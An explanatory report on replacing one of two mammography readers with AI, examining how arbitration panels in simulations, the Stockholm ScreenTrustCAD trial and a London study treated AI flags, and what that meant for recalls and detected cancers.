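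Across 149,105 screens, replacing one reader with AI found 33 more cancers (3.1%) and led to 354 fewer unnecessary recalls (6%). Arbitrations rose by only 11.6%, partly because the AI flagged slightly fewer women without cancer than the average radiologist.

In the invented example, this arbitrator would recall about 358 of the 800 women flagged only by AI, including nearly all of the 15 with cancer. The second-reader rule would recall none of them. The choice of assumption alone therefore changes the recall rate by 3.6 percentage points.

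The Victorian researchers argued against the second-reader rule, which uses an earlier reader as the arbitrator, because human readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers even when they work independently. This criticism is fair, but their own arbitrator has the opposite fault, because it catches 97.5% of cancers however hard they are to see.

They then let the AI's opinion sway the arbitrator. When the two disagreed, the arbitrator switched to the AI's side in a fixed share of cases, which the researchers varied from none to half. They ran three versions:

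- The arbitrator switched whether or not the AI was right. This represents automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.
- The arbitrator switched only when the AI was right.
- The arbitrator switched only when the AI was wrong.

When the simulated arbitrator switched to the AI's decision only if the AI was right, false alarms fell but the number of cancers found hardly changed, because the arbitrator already caught nearly all of them. In the other two versions, the programme found fewer cancers, and its sensitivity dropped below that of ordinary double reading once the arbitrator switched in roughly 30% of disagreements.

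The researchers took this as a sign that the arrangement is fairly robust. But that margin depends on the generous starting accuracy, and all three versions assume that the AI sways the arbitrator towards its own reading, so none represents a panel that distrusts the AI's flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists were up to three times as likely to trust a human opinion as the AI's, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*.

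### Trying a range of decisions

Marinovich's first analysis of the Western Australian screens also used the second reader's opinion where there was no arbitration decision. According to Elhakim and colleagues' summary, the recall rate and sensitivity were both lower than with two human readers. Marinovich's group later ran 1,000 simulations that randomly assigned outcomes to the 20,120 disagreements without an arbitration decision, varying the recall thresholds to represent strict or lenient arbitrators.

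This method shows how much the recall rate depends on arbitrators, though it doesn't predict their decisions. For each additional 1% of the 20,120 women that arbitrators recall, the programme makes 201 more recalls and its recall rate rises by 0.18 percentage points. If they recalled 2%, the rate would rise by about 0.4 points. If they recalled 23%, as English arbitrators did when two human readers disagreed, it would rise by 4.2 points, which is about the entire recall rate of many English centres. A service could use the same calculation to decide how many women flagged only by AI its panel can recall.

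### Which estimates have held up

The predicted rise in arbitrations has held up best. Warren and colleagues describe the increases in London as broadly in line with the earlier simulations. The prediction that recalls need not rise has also held so far, both in their study and in ScreenTrustCAD, because real panels dismissed most of the AI's additional flags, as the second-reader rule had assumed they would.

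The large gain in interval cancer detection was not reproduced when panels in London made the arbitration decisions. The first reader or the AI flagged 44 of 136 interval cancers, and the panels recalled 12 of those 44 women (27%). The Danish simulation with the more lenient operating point had kept 130 interval cancers, compared with 139 flagged by the AI alone. Sharma and colleagues' rule had kept 24% of the interval cancers that the AI flagged, so its cruder assumption came closer to the panels' actual decisions on this measure.

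If Danish panels were as sceptical as the London ones, they would recall about 40 of those women instead of 130. Sensitivity would then be around 72%, below the 73.9% that two human readers achieved, so the simulated benefit would become a loss. This is a rough calculation because it combines results from two countries and two AI systems.

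## How a consensus panel treated AI flags and radiologists' flags in the same trial

In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which AI and one radiologist found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, the same panels judged flags from AI and from radiologists. This makes it possible to compare how they treated the two. The panels recalled women three times as often when one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. Yet cancer was much more common among women recalled on the AI's flag alone than among those recalled on one radiologist's flag. The panels may have distrusted the AI, but they could also have produced these figures by holding every flag to the same standard.

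### Who sat on the panel and what they saw

The trial ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI system from Lunit read every examination, and the hospital followed the consensus meeting's decision on any flag. Afterwards, the researchers worked out which cases each combination of readers would have sent to the meeting and counted the actual decisions on those cases.

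Dembrower and colleagues explained in their 2023 paper on the trial that each panel consisted of whichever two radiologists were available, so members might or might not have read the case earlier. All came from the hospital's 11 breast radiologists, who had a median of 17 years' experience and included Karin Dembrower, the study's leader. The team held a workshop on interpreting the AI's scores and markings, and Dembrower then trained her colleagues on the job.

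The AI gave each image a score, and the highest became the score for the whole examination. A score of 53.4 or more counted as a flag. For every case, the panel could see the examination score, an outline around any suspicious spot and a separate score for that spot. When only radiologists had flagged a case, the panel could therefore see that the AI had not, and when only the AI had flagged it, the panel knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious.

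The trial compares panel decisions about different women, because no panel judged the same mammogram both as an AI's flag and as a radiologist's. Differences between the women's images may have affected those decisions.

### Recalls and cancers by who raised the flag

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the panels' decisions for 54,991 women, 5,489 of whom had at least one flag. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found divided by the number of flagged cases.

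| Who flagged the case | Flagged | Recalled | Consensus recall proportion | Cancers | PPV of recall | Cancers per flagged case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 | 14.2% | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 | 57.2% | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 38.6% | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 82.6% | 137 | 34% | 28.3% |

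The panels were also more likely to recall women flagged by two radiologists than women flagged by the AI and one radiologist. But only one in 40 of the women recalled after two radiologists' flags had cancer, compared with one in four of those recalled after flags from the AI and one radiologist. Cases the AI had not flagged accounted for 46% of all recalls and 8% of the cancers.

The last column gives minimum figures, because a cancer counts only if the panel recalled the woman. The AI's flags had the higher yield in both comparisons. For single flags, the evidence is weak, because if the true yields were equal, a gap as large as 19 cancers to 9 would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The gap between 9.7% and 1.4% is far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

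Of the 19 AI-only cancers, 11 were invasive, and five of those were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes. These figures come from subtracting the counts for two radiologists from those for all three readers in the 2023 paper. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* shows images from two of the women. One, aged 55, had a score of 73, which led to the discovery of a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already reached a lymph node. The other, aged 49, had a 6 mm invasive tumour and a score of 54, barely above the operating point.

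Still, a larger share of the AI-only cancers than of those found by two radiologists were ductal carcinoma in situ, which may never harm the woman. *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, in Diagnostic Imaging, reports that the PPV for invasive cancer alone was 13% for AI-only flags and about 3% for one radiologist's flags. The AI-only PPV was therefore about four times as high, down from more than six times when ductal carcinoma in situ was included. The PPV for invasive cancer was 17.9% when the AI and one radiologist both flagged the exam, and 2.3% when two radiologists did.

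### Why the totals differ from the first report

The rows of the table add up to 1,353 recalls, but the paper's abstract gives 1,348. The flagged cases do add up to the published total, and the published percentages match the rows, so the discrepancy may be an error in the recall total. Even if all five extra recalls were wrongly counted in the AI-only row, removing them would lower the proportion recalled there only from 4.6% to 4.3%.

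The differences from the 2023 paper, which covered 55,581 women, 1,716 recalls and 269 cancers, are larger. The later analysis has 590 fewer women, 363 fewer recalls and 34 fewer cancers. The women left out were not typical, because 513 of the 590 had been flagged.

The abstract gives no reason for the exclusion, but most of these women had probably reported a lump when they came for screening. Sweden counts cancers in such women as found by screening, and the original trial plan included a separate analysis without them. A radiologist has good reason to flag a woman with a lump even if her mammogram looks normal, whereas the AI analyzes only the image. Of the 513 excluded women who had been flagged, radiologists had flagged 501 and the AI 160, which fits this explanation.

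Missing data can't explain most of the gap. In the 2023 analysis, the researchers used the AI's result for the 124 examinations that had no second radiologist's opinion. Even if they later dropped all of these, 466 women would still be unaccounted for.

The exclusion narrowed the difference between AI flags and radiologists' flags rather than creating it. The 2023 counts imply 1,898 AI-only flags, 87 recalls and 19 cancers, almost the same as in the 2025 analysis. For cases that radiologists flagged and the AI passed, the recall proportion was 30% in the 2023 data and 25% in the 2025 analysis.

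### Did the panel hold AI flags to a stricter standard?

Suppose a panel recalls a woman whenever her chance of cancer seems to exceed some threshold. If it sets a higher threshold for AI flags than for radiologists' flags, it will recall fewer of the AI flags, and those it recalls will more often turn out to be cancer. The trial showed this pattern. Economists use similar reasoning, called an outcome test, to look for racial bias in police searches. If searches of one group turn up contraband less often, the police may be searching that group on weaker grounds.

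The test has a well-known weakness because it compares averages, while the standard concerns the borderline cases. In an invented example, a panel considers 1,000 flags from single radiologists and 1,000 from the AI alone, and judges each woman's chance of cancer correctly. The table gives two possible mixes of AI flags.

| Chance of cancer | Radiologists' flags | AI flags, mix A | AI flags, mix B |
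|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| 3.4% | 142 | 0 | 96 |
| 0.1% | 858 | 954 | 858 |

With mix A, a panel will produce the trial's figures if it applies one standard throughout and recalls every woman whose chance of cancer is above 3%. It will recall 14.2% of the radiologists' flags and 4.6% of the AI's, with PPVs of 3.4% and 22%. With mix B, it gets the same figures only by dismissing 96 women whom it would have recalled if a radiologist had flagged them. The dismissed women include about one with cancer in mix A and about four in mix B. Recall proportions and PPVs are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine whether the panel used one standard.

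If a panel recalls the most suspicious cases first, the least suspicious woman it recalls cannot have a higher chance of cancer than the average recalled woman. The cancer rate among recalled women is therefore an upper limit on the panel's threshold for recall. That threshold was at most about 3.4% for women flagged by one radiologist and about 2.5% for those flagged by two. For women flagged only by AI, it could have been anywhere up to 22%, including 3%.

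The trial gives firmer evidence that panels were lenient towards colleagues than that they were harsh towards the AI. Of the 623 women recalled although the AI had not flagged them, 605 did not have cancer, and they made up more than half of all the false alarms. The outcomes for the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and the panels did not recall are still unknown. If the panels had recalled women flagged by a single radiologist at the same 4.6% rate as women flagged only by the AI, they would have made 178 fewer recalls and missed at most nine cancers, depending on how well they could rank the cases.

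### Whether the AI's findings were harder to see

Panels may also have dismissed AI-only flags because they could see nothing wrong. Two radiologists had already passed each of these mammograms, and the panel consisted of two more radiologists. When a radiologist had flagged a mammogram, at least one person had already seen something suspicious.

In the 2023 counts, 28 of the 87 women recalled on AI-only flags had a biopsy, and 19 of them had cancer. Of the 160 women recalled when only the second radiologist had flagged them, 11 had a biopsy and eight had cancer. The panels therefore seem to have recalled AI-only cases mainly when the abnormality was fairly convincing. They may have distrusted the AI, or the AI's other marks may have looked harmless.

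In all 19 AI-only cancers, the AI had marked the place where the biopsy later found the disease. This is limited evidence that the AI locates cancers accurately, because if it had marked a harmless spot in a woman who had cancer elsewhere, the panel would probably have dismissed the case, and the trial would not have counted her cancer.

Panels had reason to give some weight to two colleagues having passed a case, but it is hard to know how much. In a news item from the trial hospital, Capio S:t Göran, Dembrower said that radiologists tend to agree with one another and see the same things. If two radiologists overlook the same subtle cancer for the same reason, the second opinion adds little to the first. A panel that treats their opinions as independent will be too confident in dismissing the AI's flag.

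An experiment could separate these explanations by showing panels the same mammograms with the source of the flag hidden or switched. A less direct method is to compare the trial's strict and lenient pairs, which should have seen broadly similar cases because the hospital formed its panels from whoever was available. If the lenient pairs recalled more AI-only flags and found more cancers among them, the difference would show how many more cancers additional recalls can find. Nineteen cancers are too few for this analysis, but a national programme could collect enough.

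### What more recalls might have found

If the panels had recalled AI-only flags as often as a single radiologist's, they would have recalled about 267 women instead of 86. These 181 additional recalls would have raised the overall recall rate from about 2.5% to 2.8%. The number of cancers they would have found depends on the PPV:

| PPV of the additional recalls | Additional cancers found |
|---|---|
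| 1% | 2 |
| 3.4%, as for one radiologist's flags | 6 |
| 22%, as for the AI-only flags actually recalled | 40 |

Forty is hardly plausible. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that, according to Dembrower, screening detects about 70% of breast cancers in the Swedish programme. If the 250 cancers that two radiologists found in the trial were 70% of the total, there were roughly 107 others. In the British and Hungarian studies of old mammograms, AI systems flagged between 25% and 41% of interval cancers. At those rates, the Stockholm system would have flagged about 27 to 44 of the 107, and the panels would have needed to pick out nearly all of them with only 181 recalls.

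Finding six cancers seems more attainable. If the 1,800 women whose AI-only flags the panels dismissed were later diagnosed with cancer at the same rate as Norwegian women whom consensus meetings did not recall after readers disagreed (1.3%), about 23 of them would have cancer. Recalling 181 of the 1,800 at random would find about two of those cancers, so the panels would have to choose nearly three times as well as chance to find six. If they did, the additional recalls would find cancer as often as the recalls they already made when only one radiologist had flagged a woman, and it would be hard to justify treating the AI's flags more strictly.

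The 388 women whom panels did not recall, although both the AI and one radiologist had flagged them, may be a better group in which to look for missed cancers. If panels had recalled women with this combination of flags as often as women flagged by two radiologists, they would have recalled about 118 more. Nobody knows how many cancers those recalls would have found either, but a radiologist had already seen something suspicious in each case, and nearly one in ten of all the women flagged by the AI and one radiologist had a confirmed cancer.

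### What the researchers concluded, and the missing follow-up

In their 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggested that knowing two radiologists had found nothing made the panel more likely to dismiss a flag raised only by AI. They thought the trial had therefore probably underestimated the AI's ability to find cancer. The 2025 paper describes a "differential reliance" on AI and human opinions and again says that the benefits of AI may be understated. But it adds that the AI's findings may simply be less obvious to radiologists.

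*Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, the title of Grimm's (2025) editorial published with the second paper, overstates the evidence. To show that the radiologists were wrong, researchers would have to find cancers among the women the radiologists dismissed. According to AuntMinnie, Grimm himself says that longer follow-up is needed to measure the missed cancers.

The trial team had planned from the start a 23-month follow-up to identify interval cancers in women whom a radiologist or the AI had flagged but the panel had dismissed. In December 2024, Dembrower said she expected the interval-cancer results by June 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024). The March 2025 paper still described the analysis as future work. Nicholls, reporting in January 2026 on a talk she had given the previous September, mentions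 no interval-cancer results from the trial, and none seem to have been published since.

The most useful comparison in the follow-up results will be between the 1,800 women with dismissed AI-only flags and the 1,595 with dismissed flags from one radiologist. Clearly more cancers in the AI-only group would suggest that the panels' dismissals led to missed cancers, but someone would still have to check whether those cancers were visible at the marked spot. The follow-up also can't show whether using AI in place of a radiologist reduces interval cancers overall, because every woman in the trial had all three readings.

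### How the main trial result depends on the panel

AI plus one radiologist flagged more women than two radiologists did but led to 4% fewer recalls. Replacing the second radiologist with AI removes the cases that only that radiologist flagged and adds the cases that only the AI flagged. All other flagged cases reach the panel either way, so the 2023 counts for the removed and added cases explain the drop in recalls.

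| | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| Removed: flagged only by the second radiologist | −1,030 | −160 | −8 |
| Added: flagged only by the AI | +1,898 | +87 | +19 |
| AI and the first radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |

The AI added almost twice as many flags as the second radiologist, but the panels recalled 4.6% of them, compared with 15.5% of the second radiologist's. The AI arrangement would have led to more recalls than two radiologists did if the panels had recalled more than 8.4% of the AI-only flags. At 15.5%, there would have been about 8% more recalls than with two radiologists, instead of 4% fewer. A programme whose panels recall a larger share of AI-only flags should therefore not expect the Stockholm recall rate.

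The result for cancer detection is less sensitive to how panels treat AI-only flags. The researchers had decided in advance to accept detecting up to 15% fewer cancers. If the panels had dismissed every AI-only flag, the AI and the first radiologist would have been credited with 242 cancers, 3% fewer than two radiologists.

That credit, however, depends on the panel knowing about the second radiologist's flag, which would not exist in a real programme that used AI and one radiologist. When the AI and the second radiologist flagged a woman whom the first radiologist had passed, the trial counted her towards the AI arrangement, since the AI's flag was enough to send her to the panel. With only one radiologist reading, the panel would have seen only the AI's flag.

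In the 2025 table, 61 women with cancer had flags from the AI and one radiologist. If the second radiologist supplied about half of those human flags, roughly 30 cancers would have reached a real panel with only the AI's flag. That is nearly three times the 11 extra cancers in the main result. The panel would probably have recognised many of them, because they were visible to at least one radiologist, but it is unlikely to have recalled quite as many. In a real programme, though, an AI-only flag means that one radiologist has cleared the mammogram instead of two, which might make the panel readier to recall.

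In June 2023, the hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI. Imaging Technology News (2024) compares July 2023 to March 2024 with the same months of 2018 and 2019, using figures announced by Lunit. The recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. AuntMinnie reports that the share of examinations flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, so the share of flagged cases that panels recalled fell from about 38% to about 29%, a drop similar to the one in the trial. The panels thus kept dismissing most of the extra flags even when only one radiologist had read the images.

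It is unclear whether the hospital found more cancers. Both outlets report that detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000 women, but the counts in the AuntMinnie article (93 cancers in 16,217 women before and 154 in 26,629 after) give rates of 5.7 and 5.8. Either way, detection did not fall. But the two periods are five years apart, and the women screened and the staff may have changed as well as the software.

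According to Nicholls, attention is now shifting to using AI as the only initial reader. Among the cases the AI flagged in the trial, there were 246 detected cancers and 861 recalls, 2% fewer cancers and 47% fewer recalls than with two radiologists. But for 227 of those 246 cancers, the panel also knew that at least one radiologist had flagged the case. A panel would not have that information if AI were the only initial reader, so these results are weak evidence of how many of the 246 cancers the panel would find.

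## Which correct AI flags are overruled at arbitration, and why

Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from two London centres, so they already have the follow-up that the Stockholm trial still lacks. Their arbitrators overruled the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer at the time or developed it within 39 months. Some of these decisions were missed chances to find a cancer early. In many others, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place on the mammogram.

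### What the arbitrators saw

The analysis included 45,602 women from a sample of 50,000 aged 50 to 70. Half the sample came from each centre, and most were screened in 2016. Nearly all those left out had images that the AI could not process, for instance because of breast implants. The centres' files held fewer interval cancers than expected from national figures, so the team added cases from other years to make up the difference.

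The 22 arbitrators worked in pairs and settled 8,732 cases. Of these, 3,449 had two human opinions and 5,283 had one human and one AI opinion. The arbitrators were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers with an average of 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. To prepare, they watched a ten-minute video and worked through 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision next to the true outcome.

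A pair first looked at the new mammograms and any from the previous round. They then saw the original readers' notes and sketches, which research radiographers had copied out without the outcome. In the AI cases, the notes gave only the first reader's opinion, and the pair saw the AI's images along with them. These images had a box around each area that scored above the operating point. The software did not show the scores, so a box around an area that had barely passed looked the same as one around an obvious tumour.

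The pair then decided whether to recall the woman and drew their own box around anything they would recall her for. They also recorded whether the prior images had changed their decision and how satisfied they were with the AI's assessment.

The study's public trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022), describes this as simulated use of the AI. The pairs knew their decisions would not affect anyone's care. They also always knew which flags came from the AI, so the study cannot separate their reaction to the source from their reaction to the images.

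### Why the sensitivity looks so low

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly clears, was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five percentage points on either measure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse with AI to 3.2 points better, so even its lower end was well within that limit.

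The original programme's sensitivity is low, at 48.7%, because the long follow-up also counts cancers found after the original screen. Of the 723 women with cancer, 352 had it found at that screen, 136 had an interval cancer and 235 had a next-round cancer. Many of the 371 later cancers were probably invisible at the time of the mammogram, or did not exist yet, so no reader could come close to 100% sensitivity.

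Kelly and colleagues tested the same software at five services and reported a sensitivity of 54% for all cancers diagnosed within 39 months and 91% for those found at screening.

### What arbitration removed

The long follow-up lets us examine whether AI would have found cancers earlier. The table shows how many women with cancer were flagged under each arrangement, and how many of them were still recalled after arbitration. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

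| Cancers | Total | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the human and AI pair had flagged 73 more of the interval and next-round cancers than two human readers had, but after arbitration the difference was ten. Sensitivity with AI fell from 32.4% to 8.8% for interval cancers and from 34.0% to 8.1% for next-round cancers. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

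The pairs dismissed 26 of the cancers found at the original screen with two human readers and 24 with AI, so these losses have little to do with AI. The original programme had recalled all of these women, so the 26 dismissals show how much arbitration can vary even when the new arbitrators see the same two opinions.

The pairs dismissed a larger share of the later cancers under the AI arrangement than under two human readers. Centre 2 offers the cleaner comparison because every flag there goes to arbitration. Its pairs dismissed 15 of the 29 later cancers that two human readers had flagged, and 48 of the 63 that the first reader or the AI had flagged. They may have trusted the AI less, or the cancers it added may have been harder to see.

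In the arrangement that used AI, the pairs dismissed 117 cancers. The AI had flagged 93 of them, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24. Of the 93, 13 were found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The next table compares these 93 with the AI's false flags. The number of flags on women with cancer is again an estimate from published percentages.

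| Women flagged by the AI | Flags | Dismissed | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 | 76% |
| Next-round cancer | about 68 | 52 | 76% |
| No cancer within the follow-up | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

(The shares are of all AI flags, including those at centre 1 that led straight to recall, so the pairs' own dismissal rates must have been slightly higher.)

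The arbitrating pairs recalled nearly all the women whose cancers the NHS had originally found. But they dismissed the AI's flags about as often for women whose cancers were found later as for women with no cancer, so arbitration was no better than chance at telling these two groups apart.

This is less bad than it sounds, because a cancer counts as interval or next-round only if the programme has already failed to find it from the same images. The easily recognisable cancers were in the first row of the table, and the pairs were left with those their colleagues had missed.

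### Where the AI had put its boxes

Among the 93, an AI flag counted as correct if the woman had cancer, wherever the AI had placed its boxes. To check the boxes' locations, experts who took no part in the arbitration marked each cancer on the mammograms. For cancers diagnosed later, they used the diagnostic images, where available, to work out where the tumour would have been. A box counted as a hit if it overlapped the cancer in at least one view.

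The experts could place the cancer in 84 of the 93 women:

- In 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- Four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly.

In the last group, the pairs judged a spot without cancer to be harmless, which is hard to call a mistake. A recall might still have found the cancer, because the AI usually marks at least the correct breast. In Kelly and colleagues' study, it marked the correct breast in 88% of the interval cancers it flagged and the actual tumour in 58%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 86% and 53%. But an assessment clinic concentrates on the area that prompted the recall and could easily miss an early cancer elsewhere in the breast.

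Misplaced boxes do not seem to have been rarer among the women the pairs recalled, which weakens them as an explanation for the dismissals. Judging by Warren and colleagues' figures, the AI marked the wrong place in roughly 45% of all the interval and next-round cancers it flagged, whatever the pairs then decided. Among the overruled cancers, the share was 43%, or about half if the AI had correctly marked all 13 of those found at the original screen. The numbers are small, but the pairs apparently dismissed well-placed flags almost as readily as misplaced ones.

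For some of the later cancers credited to the AI arrangement, the recall was therefore probably for the wrong spot, which can also happen with two human readers. On a measure that credits only marks in the right place, the AI arrangement scored 71.4 out of 100 and the two human readers scored 70.5, with no clear difference.

### Whether there was anything to see

Even a box in the right place can surround tissue that looks normal. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) examined this in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, which covered 120 Norwegian interval cancers to which another AI system, Transpara, had given its highest risk score. Four radiologists compared the screening mammograms with the later diagnostic images. Transpara had marked the right place for 93 of the 120 cancers, but in both views for only 26.

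The reviewing radiologists then judged how visible each cancer had been. Of the 93 correctly marked cancers, 13 showed an obvious abnormality that the original readers had missed, and 12 showed subtle signs that might have justified a recall. Another 31 showed only vague signs, and 37 showed nothing that called for a recall. So about a quarter of the correctly marked cancers showed signs an arbitrator could have acted on, according to reviewers who already knew where the tumour was.

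Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) found a higher share in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*. They applied a newer version of Transpara to 46 interval cancers that followed screening with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. The AI marked 16 correctly, and the radiologists saw an obvious or a significant subtle sign in ten of those.

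If the same shares held in London, about 12 to 28 of the 44 cancers that the AI correctly marked would have been visible enough to act on. This range is rough because the software, images and screening interval differed, and the original readers had found some of the 44 cancers. Still, it suggests that the number of avoidable mistakes was well below 93.

### Extra boxes

Warren and colleagues suggest that superfluous boxes distracted the arbitrators. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. (The count covers all four images, so one harmless spot marked in two views makes two boxes.)

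Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself. In 36 of the 84 women, the AI flagged the woman but missed the cancer, so every box it drew was false. The average for all women with cancer also includes those the AI did not flag, who had no boxes. Distraction also cannot explain the decisions on the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer.

The remaining 20 women had both correct and false boxes, and the false ones could plausibly have distracted the pair. A pair that has just rejected two boxes as harmless may give the third less attention, particularly when nothing shows which box the software rated most suspicious. Flagged women without cancer had about 1.7 boxes each, so the pairs spent much of their time rejecting boxes.

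Older detection software made an average of 1.59 false marks per case in a British screening study from 2005, compared with 0.12 for the Google system.

### Prior images

Unlike the AI, the arbitrators could use prior images. These were available for 75.3% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with 50.5% of all cases that went to arbitration with AI. When there were prior images, the pairs said that these had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cancers and 60.0% of all cases. (These figures are from the paper's results. Its discussion gives 48.4% instead of 50.5%, and 71% instead of 65.7%.)

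The percentages imply that the prior images changed the decision on about 46 of the 93 women. None of the 93 was recalled, so the pairs presumably meant that they would have recalled these 46 without the prior images. No other explanation for overruling correct AI flags has such direct support from the arbitrators.

The comparison with other cases is weaker evidence. Women with cancer tend to be older at screening than other women, and older women are more likely to have been screened before, which could explain some of the gap between 75.3% and 50.5%. The pairs also relied on prior images almost as often in the cases they got right as in the cases they got wrong.

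Prior images can give radiologists good reason to dismiss an AI flag. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both placed in their top 5% for risk, although the women remained free of cancer for years. Two radiologists assessed half of the mammograms with prior images and half without. They rated 56 of 60 as normal with prior images, but only 35 of 60 without. Under the Norwegian rule, four mammograms in the first group and 25 in the second would have gone to a consensus meeting. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, so they would probably have been more suspicious of both groups in practice.

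A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In the study, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2024), eight readers assessed 72 mammograms with and without prior images. Their specificity was 91.1% with prior images and 76.3% without, and their sensitivity did not change significantly.

Comparing a mammogram with earlier ones therefore prevents many false alarms, but it can lead readers to dismiss a slow-growing cancer. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but a few of the 46 women may have had one that was cancer.

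AI developers can remove this disadvantage. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara® Temporal Comparison*, an addition to the software that Koch and colleagues tested now compares findings with up to three earlier mammograms. The company claims a gain in sensitivity of up to 8%, based on an internal analysis. If an AI had already considered the prior images, arbitrators could no longer assume that it had flagged something old and stable.

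### No stated reason, and limited trust

A human reader who flags a mammogram leaves a note or a sketch, but the Google system only draws a box. The box does not show whether the system detected a mass or calcifications (specks of calcium, which are common and mostly harmless), or how suspicious it rated the finding.

The type of finding matters because the arbitrators had come to distrust AI flags on calcifications. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 said the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications. Twelve said it was unreliable when there were prior images, and six gave both answers. The Norwegian review supports the first complaint, since calcifications alone accounted for about 70% of the false flags there, but they also accounted for 25% of the cancers with high AI scores. An arbitrator who learns to discount flags on calcifications will therefore be right most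 of the time but will occasionally dismiss a cancer.

Fifteen of the 21 said they trusted the AI's information "somewhat", the second-lowest of five levels. One chose the lowest level, four chose "moderately" and one chose "very". This level of trust seems reasonable, since about 88% of the software's flags were wrong, counting every cancer diagnosed within 39 months as a correct flag.

The pairs were also dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the overruled cancers, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with AI. This difference does little to explain why they overruled it, because anyone who has just rejected a flag is likely to be dissatisfied with it, whether they distrusted the AI, found the box misplaced or saw no change from the prior image.

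In Google's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) emphasise trust more. They write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI on 93 cancers, and they call for research on building trust among experts and making the AI's results easier to explain. They do not mention that the AI had failed to mark the cancer in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour could be located.

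Better explanations could help only the 44 women whose cancers the AI marked correctly and the four in whom it marked one of several cancers. In the other 36, a clear explanation would have made the flag easier to dismiss. Showing a score may not be enough, since the Stockholm panels saw one and still dismissed most AI-only flags.

Warren and colleagues also propose telling arbitrators which of the AI's flags turned out to be cancer. This addresses a gap, because their readers arbitrated thousands of cases without learning any of the outcomes. In routine screening, though, feedback on a dismissed flag can take three years to arrive.

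### What it would cost to overrule fewer flags

The pairs correctly dismissed 2,307 false AI flags, about 25 for every flagged cancer they dismissed. If they had upheld every AI flag, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9.2%. At best, one in 26 of the additional recalls would have found a cancer, or one in 55 if the clinics had found only the 44 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. Among the women who were actually recalled, either by the pairs or directly, recall found cancer in one in five.

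A programme would therefore have to choose which flags to uphold. Warren and colleagues suggest sending women straight to recall when the AI score is very high. This would prevent the panel from overruling those flags, but it would help with the later cancers only if the AI gave them high scores, which the study did not test.

Live screening offers some evidence that people can pick out the correct flags. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues found that a workflow with additional reviews of AI flags raised cancer detection by 10.4% without increasing the number of women recalled. The gain in London was about 3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Aberdeen used different software and kept a second human reader for some cases. Women in Aberdeen also had real assessments, which can confirm a cancer at the time of recall. In London, a recall counted as correct only if the woman's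 cancer had been found within 39 months through her usual care.

Warren and colleagues also suggest offering some women an earlier follow-up or a different kind of scan. Their data give fair support for including women whose AI flag a panel dismissed. Of the 2,400 such women in London, 3.9% had cancer within 39 months, compared with about 0.6% of women whom neither the first reader nor the AI flagged.

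Dismissed AI flags also seem to carry at least as much risk of cancer as dismissed human ones. *Does arbitration work?* (Williams, Deane and colleagues, 2021) reports on 829 women at an English hospital trust whom arbitrators had returned to routine screening after human readers disagreed. At the next screen, 11 of them (1.3%) had cancer in the flagged breast. The corresponding share for dismissed AI flags in London was 2.2%, although that includes cancers in the other breast.

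## How seeing an AI opinion or score changes what readers and panels decide

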